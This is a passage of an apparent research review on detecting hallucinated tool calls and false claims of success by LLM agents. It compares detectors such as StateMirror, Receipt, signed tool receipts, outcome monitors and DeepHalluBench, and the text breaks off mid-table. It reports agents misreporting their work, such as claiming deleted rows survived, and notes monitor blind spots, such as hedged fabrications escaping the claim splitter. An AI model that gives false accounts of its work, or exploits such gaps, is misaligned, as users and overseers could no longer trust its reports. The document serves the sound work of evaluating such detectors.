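Shan and colleagues trace only 13 of the 390 misses to the checks themselves. In 288 cases, StateMirror failed to extract the relevant assumption from the code or command, or to reconstruct a file that the action relied on. It often overlooked the arguments of library functions and the options of commands. The action-only baseline missed just 30 hallucinated calls, so in the other 360 misses StateMirror found something to check, but the false assumption either was not on its list or passed the check.

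Better extraction would help only up to a point. In *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem, code that uses library features that don't exist. They examined 600 cases by hand and judged that a tool that reads code without running it could catch between 48.5% and 77% of them, depending on the benchmark. Reading the code won't reveal errors that depend on the data, such as those that occur when a column mixes text with numbers.

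An existence check also doesn't show whether the thing it finds is the right one. Attackers sometimes publish a malicious package under a name that language models tend to invent. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) points out that a detector that looks names up in the public registry will then find the package and pass it. StateMirror checks installed packages, so it would pass the fake package only after someone had installed it. Such cases are unlikely to be among the 390 misses, because the search for test cases started from visible failures.

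Most of the 64 false positives come from timing. For example, a command might run a program that writes a results file, then open that file. The file doesn't exist when StateMirror checks, but it will by the time the command needs it. In other cases, StateMirror mistook ordinary text for a file path, or the restored workspace lacked something temporary that had been there in the original run. That last kind of mistake comes from the test set-up and shouldn't happen in live use.

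StateMirror missed a much larger share of hallucinated calls in successful runs than in failed ones. Shan and colleagues measured a recall of 0.532 on 823 hallucinated calls from SWE-agent runs that ended in a correct fix, compared with 0.858 for the same agent's failed runs. They attribute the drop mainly to temporary files and to errors that appear only while a program is running, neither of which StateMirror can check in advance.

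Precision on the successful runs was 0.989, but only because 95% of the calls were hallucinated. The set contained only 43 sound calls, and the published figures imply that StateMirror flagged 5 of them, a false positive rate of 12%, twice the rate in the main test. With so many hallucinated calls, flagging everything would have given an F1 of 0.975, against StateMirror's 0.692.

### With a realistic share of hallucinated calls

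Before building StateMirror, Shan and colleagues examined 4,398 SWE-agent runs and found that 9,595 of 120,801 calls, or 7.9%, were hallucinated. Hallucinated calls make up 56% of the test set. Such high shares are common in test sets. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* covers eleven evaluations in which attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the cases, and none varied that share.

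The recall and false positive rate from the test can be applied to the 120,801 calls:

| Detector | True flags | False flags | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StateMirror | 6,924 | 6,429 | 52% | 0.60 |
| Kimi K3 | 4,274 | 18,585 | 19% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 5,130 | 33,151 | 13% | 0.21 |
| Codex 5.6 Sol | 5,198 | 42,895 | 11% | 0.18 |
| Action-only | 9,390 | 99,955 | 9% | 0.16 |

StateMirror's precision falls from 94% to 52%. Qwen3.7 Plus, the judge with the best original F1, falls from 69% to 13%. The action-only baseline drops from second place to last. Naagarajan and Streif found the same effect with a detector that flags failed runs. Its precision was at least 97% on a test set in which 87% of the runs had failed, but they calculate that it would be 25% if 5% of the runs had failed.

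These figures are illustrative and almost certainly understate how well StateMirror works. The sound calls in the test were all suspected failures, so they were unusually likely to look wrong. Most of an agent's calls are routine, such as listing a folder that exists, and StateMirror should be much less likely to flag them by mistake.

A live trial supports this. StateMirror monitored SWE-agent on 385 tasks and raised 50 warnings in 3,829 actions. The action failed immediately after 46 of them, so precision was about 92%. The false positive rate from the test would have produced around 220 false warnings, but there were at most four. The true rate on everyday calls may therefore be closer to 0.1% than to 6%. However, four is a small number to base a rate on, and with only about ten actions per task, the trial may not have covered whole runs. Nobody has run a similar trial with the judges,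 which might also do better on routine calls than the table suggests.

How precise a detector needs to be depends on how much harm a wrong flag does. Trębacz and colleagues would rather miss some problems than raise false alarms, because people read their reviewer's comments and will stop using it if too many are wrong. With StateMirror, the agent reads the warning and proposes another call. Recovering from a hallucinated call took a median of three steps in the preliminary study. If a correct flag saves three steps and a wrong one adds one, a precision of 52% saves about one step per flag on average, while a precision of 13% adds about half a step.

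In 79 runs where StateMirror found a hallucinated call, blocking the call reduced the agent's working time by 15.8% and its token use by 11.8%. The agent solved 48 tasks both with and without blocking. Without it, the agent would still have received an error message, usually on the very next line, so blocking mostly saved it from making a failed call and recovering.

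## Receipt: commands that report success without doing the work

StateMirror checks a tool call before it runs. A call can pass that check and still not do what the agent wanted, with nothing in the result to show it. When a program ends, it returns a number called its exit status. By convention, 0 means success and any other number means something went wrong. Agents and the detectors that read their trajectories rely on this number. *RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures when it misleads them and introduces a tool, Receipt, that gives the agent better information.

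### Questions that nobody answers

Many commands prompt the user before they act, for example to confirm a deletion or enter a passphrase. The program reads the answer from its input, which for a human user is the keyboard. An agent has no keyboard, so the harness controls the input instead. If the harness closes the input, the program receives an end-of-file marker instead of an answer and often uses a default. If the harness leaves the input open, the program waits for an answer until it reaches a time limit.

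Some commands do nothing by default when a prompt gets no answer. For example, `rm -i` asks before it deletes each file. If its input is closed, it deletes nothing but still returns 0, the exit code for success. An agent that used it to clear out old logs would have good reason to report that they were gone.

A command that gets no answer to a prompt may also go ahead by default. In the paper's main example, an agent has to add a column to a database without changing the three rows already there. The migration script (a program that changes a database's structure) prompts for confirmation before rebuilding the database. When it gets no answer because its input is closed, it drops the database, including the three rows, and returns 0, the code for success. The agent then reports that the rows "are still present".

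To see how common such behavior is, Yang and colleagues collected 158 commands that ask for input, from 77 programs, and checked what each one actually did:

| Outcome | Input closed | Terminal at which nobody types |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped with an error status | 81 | 0 |
| Did its job without needing an answer | 31 | 2 |
| Returned 0 without doing the requested action | 18 | 0 |
| Acted without the confirmation it should have had | 12 | 0 |
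| Waited until something stopped it | 14 | 123 |
| Total | 156 | 125 |

The agent can see the 81 errors, so they are less likely to mislead it than the 18 commands (11.5% of those tested) that returned 0 without acting. The migration script behaves like the 12 commands that went ahead without confirmation. Another example is `ssh-keygen`, which creates a login key with an empty passphrase.

Yang and colleagues tested eight harnesses, and seven of them, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, close a command's input when no terminal is attached.

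The 11.5% figure is not an estimate for ordinary commands, since every command in the collection was chosen because it prompts for input. Yang and colleagues also found the problem outside the collection. They replayed commands that had waited for input in public agent runs, and 70 waited again. With the input closed, 41 of the 70 returned exit code 0, which signals success, but 12 of those 41 had not done their work.

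### A fact missing from the trajectory

Suppose a cleanup command deletes the old files in one run and skips them in another, but prints the same text and returns 0 both times. The two trajectories are identical, so a detector that reads only the trajectory can't tell which run deleted the files. The judges without repository access in the StateMirror test had the same problem. When the command skips the files, its output misleads the agent as well as the detector.

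The output often contains a clue because many programs print their question before waiting for the answer. Yang and colleagues gave the last 160 characters of each tool result to a simple pattern rule and a small text classifier. Each recognized about two-thirds of the commands that were waiting at a terminal, so a careful reader could catch some of these cases. The other third left no text that the rule or the classifier could recognize.

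Missing evidence can also make a detector blame the agent for something the harness did. Yang, Li and colleagues found in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) that Claude Code's command tool on Windows altered 12.0% of the calls that carried code, escape sequences or long text. The trajectory records the call as the agent wrote it, not as the program received it. Human annotators examined 102 failed calls and traced 56 to such alterations. An LLM judge that read the trajectories blamed the agent's model for 97 of the 102.

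A detector can recover the missing fact only from another source. The verifier in *VeriCUA* (2026) inspects the live machine after the agent has finished. In one case, a user asked for one video and the agent recorded three clips. Two other detectors accepted the agent's claim of success, but the verifier found the extra clips in the device's media store.

Some false claims of success have a different cause. *RUIBench* (2026) tested coding agents that control robots, and Claude Code claimed success in 82.1% of the episodes it failed. A fresh judge, shown only the final images the agent had already received, recognized 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. In those cases the agent had the evidence but failed to use it, so a second reading was worthwhile.

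### Did the agent hallucinate?

Researchers disagree about whether an agent hallucinates when it sincerely repeats a false tool result. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) counts an action as hallucinated if it is unfaithful to the agent's instructions, its history or what it observes, and treats hallucinated actions as a subset of wrong ones. If a cleanup command returns 0 without cleaning anything up and the agent reports success, the report is wrong but faithful to what the agent observed, so it isn't a hallucination by this definition.

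Lin and colleagues conclude the opposite. They count it as an execution hallucination when an agent claims to have completed a stage of its task that it hasn't completed, regardless of the tool's output. Under *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, the agent hallucinated if the reference world is the real disk, but not if the reference world is the tool's output.

The migration script's exit status of 0 suggests that the script finished without an error, but it is no evidence that the rows survived. Unless the script printed something about the rows, the agent added the claim that they survived, and a faithfulness detector would be right to flag it.

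Yang and colleagues avoid the dispute by counting false successes, which are claims of completion that fail a check of the final state. Users care about this because the files are still there, whatever the mistake is called. By this definition, a faithfulness detector that passes the sincere cleanup report has missed a false success. The right repair also depends on the cause, since even a more honest model would make the same report until someone fixed the harness.

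### Looking for false successes in the text

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied false success in 9,876 customer-service runs from the benchmark tau2-bench. The agent claimed success in 616 of the 1,730 runs that failed. Advani asked five LLM judges to distinguish false successes from true ones, using several prompts, and none reached an AUROC above 0.65. The judges tended to accept a confident closing message as evidence that the work was done. Giving them the full task specification hardly helped.

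A much simpler classifier, which relies only on words and word pairs distinctive of false successes, did better. It reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data. When it flagged 10% of runs, it caught 72% of false successes with 50% precision. The best judge caught 13% at the same flag rate, according to Advani.

That last comparison exaggerates the difference because false successes were much more common in the judge's test. The base rate in each test equals the flag rate times precision, divided by recall, which gives about 7% for the classifier's test (0.10 × 0.50 / 0.72) and about 45% for the judge's, where precision was 58%. If 45% of runs are false successes, a detector that flags 10% of runs can catch at most 22% of the false successes, even if every flag is correct. The classifier was still clearly better. Its flags were right about seven times as often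 as random flags would have been, compared with 1.3 times for the judge's.

On a second benchmark, AppWorld, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.95. But every run in that test had failed, so the classifier only had to separate agents that claimed success from agents that admitted failure. The labels came from a status field in which the agents themselves had reported success or failure. The result doesn't show that the classifier can tell false claims of success from true ones, which is what a user needs.

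The classifier also depends on familiar wording. When Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to about 0.69.

Yang and colleagues trained a classifier of this kind on their own command-line runs to see whether it could detect false successes caused by closed input. At a 10% flag rate, it caught 6 of the 34 false successes, while random flagging would have caught three or four. An agent misled by an exit status probably writes much the same report as one that did the job, so the classifier has little to tell them apart by. It also had very few false successes to learn from.

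Yang and colleagues also tested an outcome monitor, a program that checks each tool result against rules learned from normal runs and warns the agent if the result breaks one. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) introduced this kind of program. Yang and colleagues learned their rules from 3,464 successful coding runs. When they applied a rule only to results that clearly came from a single program, the rules covered 97 of 2,709 commands, and the monitor never gave a warning.

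With a looser way of matching rules to commands, the monitor gave warnings in 8 of the 34 false successes (24%) and in 57 of 225 control runs (25%), where the command didn't query anything. The warnings were useless for finding false successes, and they didn't help the agent either. With one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the agent had six false successes with or without the monitor, and it completed slightly fewer tasks with it.

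### Reading what a program is waiting for

Receipt keeps the command's input open but supplies no answer, so a program that prompts for input usually waits instead of using its default answer. Receipt then has to distinguish a program that is waiting for an answer from one that is computing or waiting for the network. The text on the screen may look the same in each case, but the operating system's kernel keeps track of what each program is waiting for.

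Ten times a second, Receipt looks up three facts about each thread, or strand of execution, in the running command. These are the system call s that the thread is making (its current request to the kernel), the set D of inputs that the call is waiting on, and the processor time the thread has used. Let S be the set of system calls that wait for input, C the inputs that Receipt controls, and F the inputs that someone else could supply, such as a network connection. The thread may be waiting for an answer if

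s ∈ S, and D ∩ C ≠ ∅, and D ∩ F = ∅

Receipt reports a wait if, for one second, the thread is trying to read, at least one of the inputs it is waiting on belongs to Receipt, and no other party could supply any of those inputs. During that second, the command must also print nothing and the thread must use almost no processor time. The report includes the program's name, its last line of output, which is often the question, and whether Receipt stopped the program. It also includes a warning that anything the program did earlier is unverified. The agent then decides what to do next.

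Yang and colleagues also ran the migration task in Terminus 2, a harness that types the agent's commands into a terminal that stays open. The agent had already queued a command to change folders. Without Receipt, the harness typed that command as the answer to the script's question, and the script rebuilt the database. With Receipt, the harness held the command back and showed the agent the question, and the agent answered no.

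Receipt reported 102 of 120 Linux commands that wait at a terminal (85.0%). It raised no false alarms on 119 control commands, which included long computations and network waits. A watchdog that stops any command after one second without output would have stopped 82 of those controls.

Receipt reported all 14 of the Linux commands that would have returned 0 without acting if their input had been closed, but only 5 of the 10 that would have acted without confirmation. Most of the commands it missed exited or acted without waiting even though their input was open, so there was no wait to detect.

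Receipt raised no false alarms in 119 commands, which is a good result, but its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 2.5%. Commands that wait for input are rare. Yang and colleagues found 1,345 in public collections with more than 2.3 million shell calls, or less than 0.06%. At that rate, if Receipt wrongly reported one ordinary command in 1,000, only about a third of its reports would be correct. The actual share could be higher, because many of the harnesses in those collections closed the input, and more commands will wait when Receipt keeps it open.

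To test whether Receipt reduces false claims, Yang and colleagues gave five open models from 2024 a set of 15 tasks, three times each. In every task, a question stood between the agent and the action it had to take:

| Set-up | Tasks completed, of 225 | False successes |
|---|---|---|
| Input closed | 153 | 34 |
| Terminal at which nobody types | 158 | 28 |
| Receipt stops the program without explaining why | 162 | 20 |
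| Receipt with its full report | 176 | 9 |

False successes fell 74%, from 34 to 9. With three other models, they fell from 33 to 9. Explaining the problem seems to matter as well as detecting it, since false successes were about twice as common when Receipt stopped the program without reporting what it had been waiting for. A repeat with identical input and output connections gave nearly the same result, 20 against 8.

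The tasks were built around unanswered questions, so the benefit in ordinary work would be much smaller. Current models might also check their work more thoroughly than these did. But telling Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to verify the result before finishing reduced false successes only from six to five.

Receipt also detects only one cause of false success. It would not flag a program that silently does the wrong thing without prompting for input.

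### Signed receipts

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) uses "receipt" differently, to mean a signed record of a tool call. In Basu's system, NabaOS, the harness records the tool's name, digital fingerprints of its input and output, the number of results and some key facts. It signs the record with a secret key that the model can't read, so the model can't forge a receipt. The model has to cite a receipt for each claim it bases on a tool call, and a program compares the claim with the receipt.

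If an agent reports five emails and the receipt lists three, the program flags the claim. If the cited receipt doesn't exist, the agent invented the call. This would catch the runs described earlier in which the agent reported a result for a call the harness never executed. In the chiller run from Trajel, the receipt would show that the anomaly tool had returned nothing.

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 synthetic cases, two-thirds of them with a planted hallucination. It reportedly caught 91% of the hallucinations and flagged 4% of the sound cases. Detection rates ranged from 78.4% for invented sources to 94.2% for invented tool calls. The six types of hallucination were equally common, so the overall rate should equal the average of their rates, which is 87% rather than 91%. If 2% of responses were hallucinated, less than a third of the flags would be correct at either rate. Most of the planted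 errors were also simple mismatches, such as a changed count or name, of the kind the program is designed to detect.

A valid receipt shows that a call ran and what it returned, but not whether the result was true or the agent interpreted it well. If a cleanup command skips its files but returns 0, the harness signs a genuine receipt for a successful command, and the agent's report matches the receipt. Basu acknowledges this limit. Of the responses that NabaOS marked "fully verified", 1.3% were wrong, mostly because the tool had returned bad data. That share would be higher with less reliable tools.

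### Contracts learned from normal results

Outcome monitors are meant to fill this gap by testing the result itself. Panthi and Abdelfattah's monitor learns rules, which they call contracts, from normal runs. If every price in those runs was above zero, the monitor learns that prices must be positive. If a flight tool always returned the requested flight number, the monitor learns that the two must match. It accepts a rule only if the rule held in every example and there were enough examples. From 400 normal runs, it learned about 15,000 rules in total across five overlapping training sets.

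In tests with planted faults, the monitor flagged 79.6% of the faulty results and 1.39% of the clean ones. The 1.39% rate applies to each tool result, so false alarms add up over a run. In a separate test, 14 of 114 fault-free runs (12%) had at least one false warning.

The planted faults may also have been easy for the rules to catch. Panthi and Abdelfattah ran a harder test using faults modelled on real incidents and written by someone who hadn't seen the rules. Recall fell to about 46%. The monitor caught 83% of the faults in structured values, such as a field with the wrong content, but only 22% of those inside plausible text. It caught 3 of the 10 faults in which the tool returned an error page as if it were ordinary content.

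*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes the incidents, which occurred in a personal assistant agent in daily use. The system had more than 4,000 automated tests and 800 other checks, but people who happened to read its output discovered about 70% of its silent failures. The automated checks had usually reported no problem.

An outcome monitor can't detect a false result that looks normal, such as an exit status of 0 from a command that didn't do its work. Rules are also harder to learn for shell commands than for a flight or shopping tool, because an agent can combine commands in endless ways and their output has no fixed format. For the migration script, a direct check would be more reliable, such as having the harness or the agent count the rows in the database before and after the script runs.

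## DeepHalluBench: checking a research agent's claims against documents

A program can check a database by counting its rows. A research report is harder to check because the evidence is in documents written in ordinary language, and the detector has to find the right passage and interpret it. Research agents, such as OpenAI's and Google's Deep Research products, investigate a question by planning searches, reading the results and taking notes. They repeat these steps until they have enough material, then write a report with citations.

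Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, built a checker that covers this whole process. They used it to assemble DeepHalluBench, a set of 100 questions on which research agents tend to hallucinate.

### One sentence, three stages

A checker of this kind splits the agent's report into claims, looks for passages relevant to each claim, and decides whether they support it. Suppose an agent writes that a tram line "opened in 2019 and carried 12,000 passengers a day in its first year, more than the city had forecast". The checker should split this into three claims, about the opening year, the daily passenger count and the comparison with the forecast.

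Suppose also that the sentence is true. The operator's annual report gives the opening date and a total of 4.4 million passengers for the first year, and a planning document contains a forecast of 10,000 a day. Each stage can still go wrong in both directions:

| Stage | False positive: it flags the true sentence | False negative: it passes a false version |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | It drops "in its first year", and today's figure of 15,000 contradicts what is left | The agent invents the forecast but writes "probably more than the city had forecast", and the splitter discards this as speculation |
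| Finding evidence | It returns news stories about the line but not the annual report | The agent gives another line's figure, and the search returns a page about that other line |
| Deciding | It doesn't divide 4.4 million by 365 | It accepts the operator's remark that demand "exceeded expectations" as proof of a city forecast that never existed |

The discarded forecast is realistic because Zhan and colleagues instruct their splitter to leave out statements with words such as "likely" or "seems". In an example from its prompt, the sentence "This approach likely improved performance by 15%" produces no claim to check. An agent that hedged its fabrications would therefore get a better score than one that stated them plainly.

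### How DeepHalluBench checks a claim

Zhan and colleagues' checker splits every document the agent retrieved into passages of 15 sentences and picks up to five that seem most relevant to the claim. Only one of these passages has to support the claim for it to pass. A small entailment model, trained to judge whether one text implies another, checks the passages first. If it is more than 99% confident that a passage supports the claim, the claim passes. Otherwise, an LLM judge decides.

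For a claim in the final report, the checker starts with the documents that the agent cited. If they don't support the claim, it searches everything else the agent retrieved. Support found there makes the error a misattribution, and if there is none, the claim counts as a fabrication. The two make up the first of four categories:

| Category | What goes wrong | Range across agents |
|---|---|---|
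| Grounding | The agent invents a claim or cites the wrong document for it | Fabrication in 10–15% of claims, misattribution in 7–21% |
| Noise-induced | It retrieves relevant evidence but doesn't use it | Score of 0.10–0.48, where 0 is best and 1 is worst |
| Intent | It ignores a condition in the question or pursues something else | 4–28% of conditions ignored, 0.4–4% of actions off course |
| Propagation | It bases a later action on an earlier hallucination | 0.2–2% of actions |

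The first two rows cover six agents. The other two cover five, because Grok's website doesn't show how it plans.

These rates are probably much higher than in ordinary use. Zhan and colleagues chose 75 of the questions from 322 candidates because two other agents had scored worst on them under the same checker. This selection would favor questions on which the checker raises false alarms as well as those on which agents hallucinate.

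### How accurate the checker is

Zhan and colleagues tested the claim-checking part on two older collections of claims. It correctly judged 95.2% of the claims in FEVER, which are checked against Wikipedia, and 87.3% of those in SciFact-Open, which are checked against scientific abstracts. The FEVER figure probably overstates its accuracy, because the team chose the passage length and a search threshold by their results on FEVER, and the entailment model had been trained partly on FEVER data. SciFact-Open is also closer to what research agents write about.

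The difference matters because most claims are sound. The checker flagged 22% of the claims made by Google's Gemini agent. If the checker is wrong equally often about sound and unsound claims, about 18% of those flags would be false at an error rate of 4.8%, and about half at 12.7%.

The real share may be lower because the judge is instructed to accept a claim when in doubt, which reduces false positives but misses more hallucinations. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure the checker's recall on real research runs, since nobody has a complete list of the hallucinations in them.

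DeepHalluBench compared its checker with human judgments. Two annotators independently reviewed 20 trajectories containing about 8,800 claims, actions and other items, and their agreement was high (kappa = 0.83). They settled their differences, used the results to improve the checker's prompts, and repeated the process twice. The share of items with a discrepancy in how the software read the web page, split the text or judged the result fell from 71% in the first round to 46% in the second and 4% in the third.

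The annotators appear to have used the same 20 trajectories each time, so the 4% error rate was measured on the trajectories used to tune the prompts. New trajectories would probably produce more errors. It is also puzzling that Zhan and colleagues give the final checker their top grade, which allows at most five minor discrepancies per trajectory, when 4% of the items would be about 18.

### Evidence that the agent left out

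A report can mislead even if its sources support every sentence. For example, an agent might find one study in favor of a drug and three against it, but mention only the favorable one. A reader couldn't tell from the report that the agent left out the other three, but the search record would show them.

To measure such omissions, Zhan and colleagues sort the retrieved passages into groups with similar content and rank the groups by relevance to the question. A group counts as used if at least one of its passages supports a claim the agent made. Each ignored group receives a penalty:

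penalty = size of the group × number of less relevant groups that the agent used / rank of the group

Suppose there are four groups, and the agent ignores only the most relevant one, which has three passages. The penalty is 3 × 3 / 1 = 9. This is the worst possible result for an agent that ignores one group, so its score is 1. If it had ignored only the least relevant group, the penalty would be zero.

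The formula gives the same penalty to an agent that overlooks a good source and to one that reads an outdated article and rightly rejects it. None of the four checks in the human audit covered this score, so it is the least tested part of the pipeline.

Zhan and colleagues also found that agents ignored information more often when few passages contained it. Among the most relevant groups of passages, agents ignored 84% of the small ones and 74% of the large ones. The researchers interpret this as a preference for repeated information. But a large group has more passages that could match a claim by chance, so some difference would appear even without such a preference.

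For the Gemini and OpenAI agents, more than 57% of the hallucinations that led to others came in the first third of the run. Zhan and colleagues inferred these links partly from whether one false claim implied another, so some of the later claims may only repeat earlier ones.

### Questions that have no answer

The right response to 25 of the questions is that there is no answer. Zhan and colleagues made each of these by changing one detail in an answerable question. For example, one original question is about a town where a stonemason carved the badge of a ship that sank on Easter Sunday. In the altered version, the ship sank on Halloween.

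A claim checker could easily miss a hallucination here. The agent may find the original town and answer the rest of the question about it, with a good source for every statement. But the town doesn't match the question, so the checker has to compare the answer with each condition the user set.

| Agent | Correct on answerable questions | Correct on questions with no answer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 28% | 28% |
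| Grok | 24% | 8% |
| Perplexity | 16% | 32% |
| Gemini | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen | 0% | 72% |
| Salesforce | 0% | 80% |

There were 25 answerable questions and 25 with no answer. Salesforce's agent had the best overall score, 40%, but answered none of the answerable questions correctly. An agent that always said there was no answer would have scored 50%, so neither column is enough on its own to judge an agent.

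The labels are correct only if the altered questions have no answer, which is hard to prove. Zhan and colleagues spent about half an hour checking each one. If a second town did fit the Halloween version, an agent that found it would be marked as hallucinating.

### Judging long documents

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues tested the deciding stage separately. Their benchmark, TRIVIA+, consists of 3,224 answers that three language models gave to questions about supplied documents, so the detector doesn't have to search for evidence. The hallucinations are natural, and 35% of the answers contain one. The published precision, recall and accuracy together imply how many sound answers each detector flagged:

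| Detector | Recall | Sound answers flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 82% | 29% | 0.694 |
| LLM judge shown three examples | 85% | 32% | 0.692 |
| Repeated sampling, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73% | 23% | 0.675 |
| LLM judge with an automatically improved prompt | 83% | 34% | 0.670 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 77% | 30% | 0.663 |
| Repeated sampling, GPT-4-mini | 84% | 47% | 0.614 |

The plain judge, which was also Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did as well as the more elaborate methods. But at a base rate of 2%, fewer than 6% of its flags would be correct. These models are old, and current ones would probably do better.

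All the detectors scored lower when the documents were longer than 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words. Chen and colleagues conclude that detectors degrade sharply on long documents. However, hallucinations were also rarer there, at 28% of answers compared with 37% for documents of 1,000 to 5,000 characters, which lowers F1 by itself. The last column gives a rough estimate of the F1 each detector would have had on long documents if its overall recall and false positive rate had stayed the same:

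| Detector | F1, 1,000–5,000 characters | F1, over 5,000 characters | Expected from the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 0.722 | 0.621 | 0.638 |
| LLM judge shown three examples | 0.732 | 0.594 | 0.633 |
| LLM judge with an improved prompt | 0.725 | 0.535 | 0.610 |
| Repeated sampling, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.732 | 0.508 | 0.628 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 0.702 | 0.504 | 0.607 |

So most of the plain judge's decline seems to come from the lower base rate, but the fine-tuned model and repeated sampling did get worse on long documents. The fine-tuned model may have got worse partly because Chen and colleagues had to leave the longest 16% of examples out of its training.

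### When the labels are wrong

People also struggle with this task. After training, individual annotators labelled only about 77% of sentences correctly, so Chen and colleagues combined the votes of up to six people. Many teams can't afford that many annotators and have to accept some wrong labels. Chen and colleagues deliberately corrupted 15% of the test labels in several ways to see how wrong labels affect a detector's measured accuracy.

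The effect depends on which labels are wrong. When a detector gives the right verdict on a mislabelled case, the test counts it as a mistake, and when it gives the wrong verdict, the test counts it as correct. Let a be the detector's true accuracy, η the share of labels that are wrong, and h the detector's accuracy on the mislabelled cases. Then

measured accuracy = a − η(2h − 1)

If the wrong labels are spread at random, most of them fall on easy cases that the detector gets right, and h is about the same as a. The plain judge's true accuracy was 74.9%, so the formula predicts a measured accuracy of 67.4%, and Chen and colleagues measured 66.4%.

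Real annotators make more of their mistakes on hard cases, where the detector is also unsure. If the detector is right about half of the mislabelled cases, h is 0.5 and the labelling errors cancel out. Chen and colleagues imitated this pattern by replacing some final labels with those of annotators who had disagreed. The judge's measured accuracy was then 72.4% or 70.7%, depending on how they chose the labels. These figures imply that the judge was right on about 58% and 64% of the mislabelled cases, respectively.

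If the labels come from a similar detector, the bias goes the other way. Chen and colleagues also used the plain judge's own verdicts as labels, about a quarter of which were wrong. The version of the judge given three examples then appeared to be 93.0% accurate, though its true accuracy was 73.8%. It must have been right on only about 12% of the cases that the plain judge had got wrong. On the rest, it made the same mistakes as the plain judge, and these counted as correct. A team that labels its test set with one LLM and evaluates a similar one on it can expect the same problem.

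### Figures flagged because of how they were written

A detector that looks for patterns in the text makes more predictable mistakes. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, used three rules to find invented figures and trends in summaries of financial text. They were testing a rule-based detector on the output of small language models, with no agent involved. Two people then labelled the summaries of 50 inputs. These are the results where the two agreed:

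| The rule looks for | Example | Sound cases flagged | Hallucinations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amounts with a currency | "USD 1.3 billion" | 7 of 54 | 1 of 88 |
| Large numbers without a currency | "3.3 billion" | 2 of 53 | 34 of 73 |
| Trends and comparisons | "revenue increased" | 9 of 75 | 16 of 35 |

In six of the seven false positives for currency amounts, the model had correctly copied a figure from the source, but the rule flagged it because it was written in a form like "$X million". In the full test, the rule flagged 14 of 40 summaries that the untuned model wrote of real company filings containing figures, which Li and Liu attribute to the same mistake. Eight of the nine false positives for trends were faithful paraphrases of the source.

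The second rule missed 46.6% of invented large numbers. In 32 of the 34 misses, the source contained no absolute figures, so any such number had to be invented. Some of the missed numbers may be amounts like "USD 3.3 billion" that the currency rule had already caught, so the three rules together may miss fewer.

### Sources that are wrong

Chen and colleagues were testing for faithfulness, so they told their annotators to label a statement as supported if the article supported it, even if they knew the statement was wrong. This often happens when the article is outdated. In one of their examples, an answer gives Bank of America's share price "today, August 08, 2024" as 39.53. The article gives the same figure for "today", but it is from August 1, so the right label is "contradicted". A checker that ignored the date would miss the contradiction.

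Sources can also contradict each other. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests what research agents do when someone adds one false document to a collection that otherwise leads to the right answer. One question asks which supplier had a valid safety certificate and delivered all its March shipments on time. Together, the certificates and delivery records show that it was Brindle Components, though no single document says so. The added document, a short review in a trade publication, names Orison Fabrication instead.

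The false document reduced the accuracy of four capable models by 66 to 88 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 82% to 16%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's from 89% to 1%. The agents often found the true records as well, but still accepted the document that stated an answer directly. Telling them to verify their findings helped only partly.

A checker that needs only one supporting passage, like Zhan and colleagues', would probably pass the Orison answer because the trade review supports it. It might also flag the correct answer, since no single passage shows that Brindle met both conditions. Rejecting every claim that some document contradicts wouldn't solve the problem, because the review contradicts the correct answer. The checker has to combine the records and decide which source to rely on.

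Models may be better at recognizing misleading documents when checking is their only task. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), research agents adopted false conclusions from misleading documents, even though models classified the same documents as misleading when asked only to check them. Adding checks before and after the research reduced these errors but didn't eliminate them.

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) try to get around unreliable sources by checking claims against the wider scientific literature instead of just the report's citations. Their checker reads the whole report for context, searches for relevant papers and generates follow-up questions about each one. On their own benchmark, it was 14.3 percentage points more accurate than GPT Researcher, a general research agent they also used as a checker.

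Accurate labels for such a benchmark are hard to get, even from experts. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to check reports in their own fields and secretly included some claims with known answers. The specialists judged only 60.8% of these claims correctly. Four in five were unsupported, so someone who rejected every one would have scored about 80%.

The specialists did much better as auditors. When a checker disagreed with an existing label, it had to present its evidence, and a specialist decided whether to change the label. After four rounds, accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9%. But the checkers that propose changes are also scored on the revised labels. If an auditor accepts a checker's mistake, that checker and any similar one will get credit for the wrong answer.

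## Semantic entropy: detectors that look for disagreement between repeated answers

Checking a claim against documents works only if some document covers it. Detectors that use repeated sampling need only the model. They ask it the same question several times and treat disagreement among its answers as a warning.

Manakul, Liusie and Gales built an early detector of this kind, SelfCheckGPT, in 2023. It compares an answer with further answers to the same prompt. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced the same year, first groups the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, which a smaller language model usually decides. In the simplest version, which Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) describe in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, the score depends only on the size of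 the groups. If c_j of the N answers fall into group j, then

semantic entropy = −Σ (c_j / N) ln(c_j / N)

where the sum runs over all groups.

### Three cases with ten samples

Suppose a detector takes ten samples and flags anything that scores above 0.5:

| Ten samples | Semantic entropy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The same wrong answer ten times | 0 | Passes it, a false negative |
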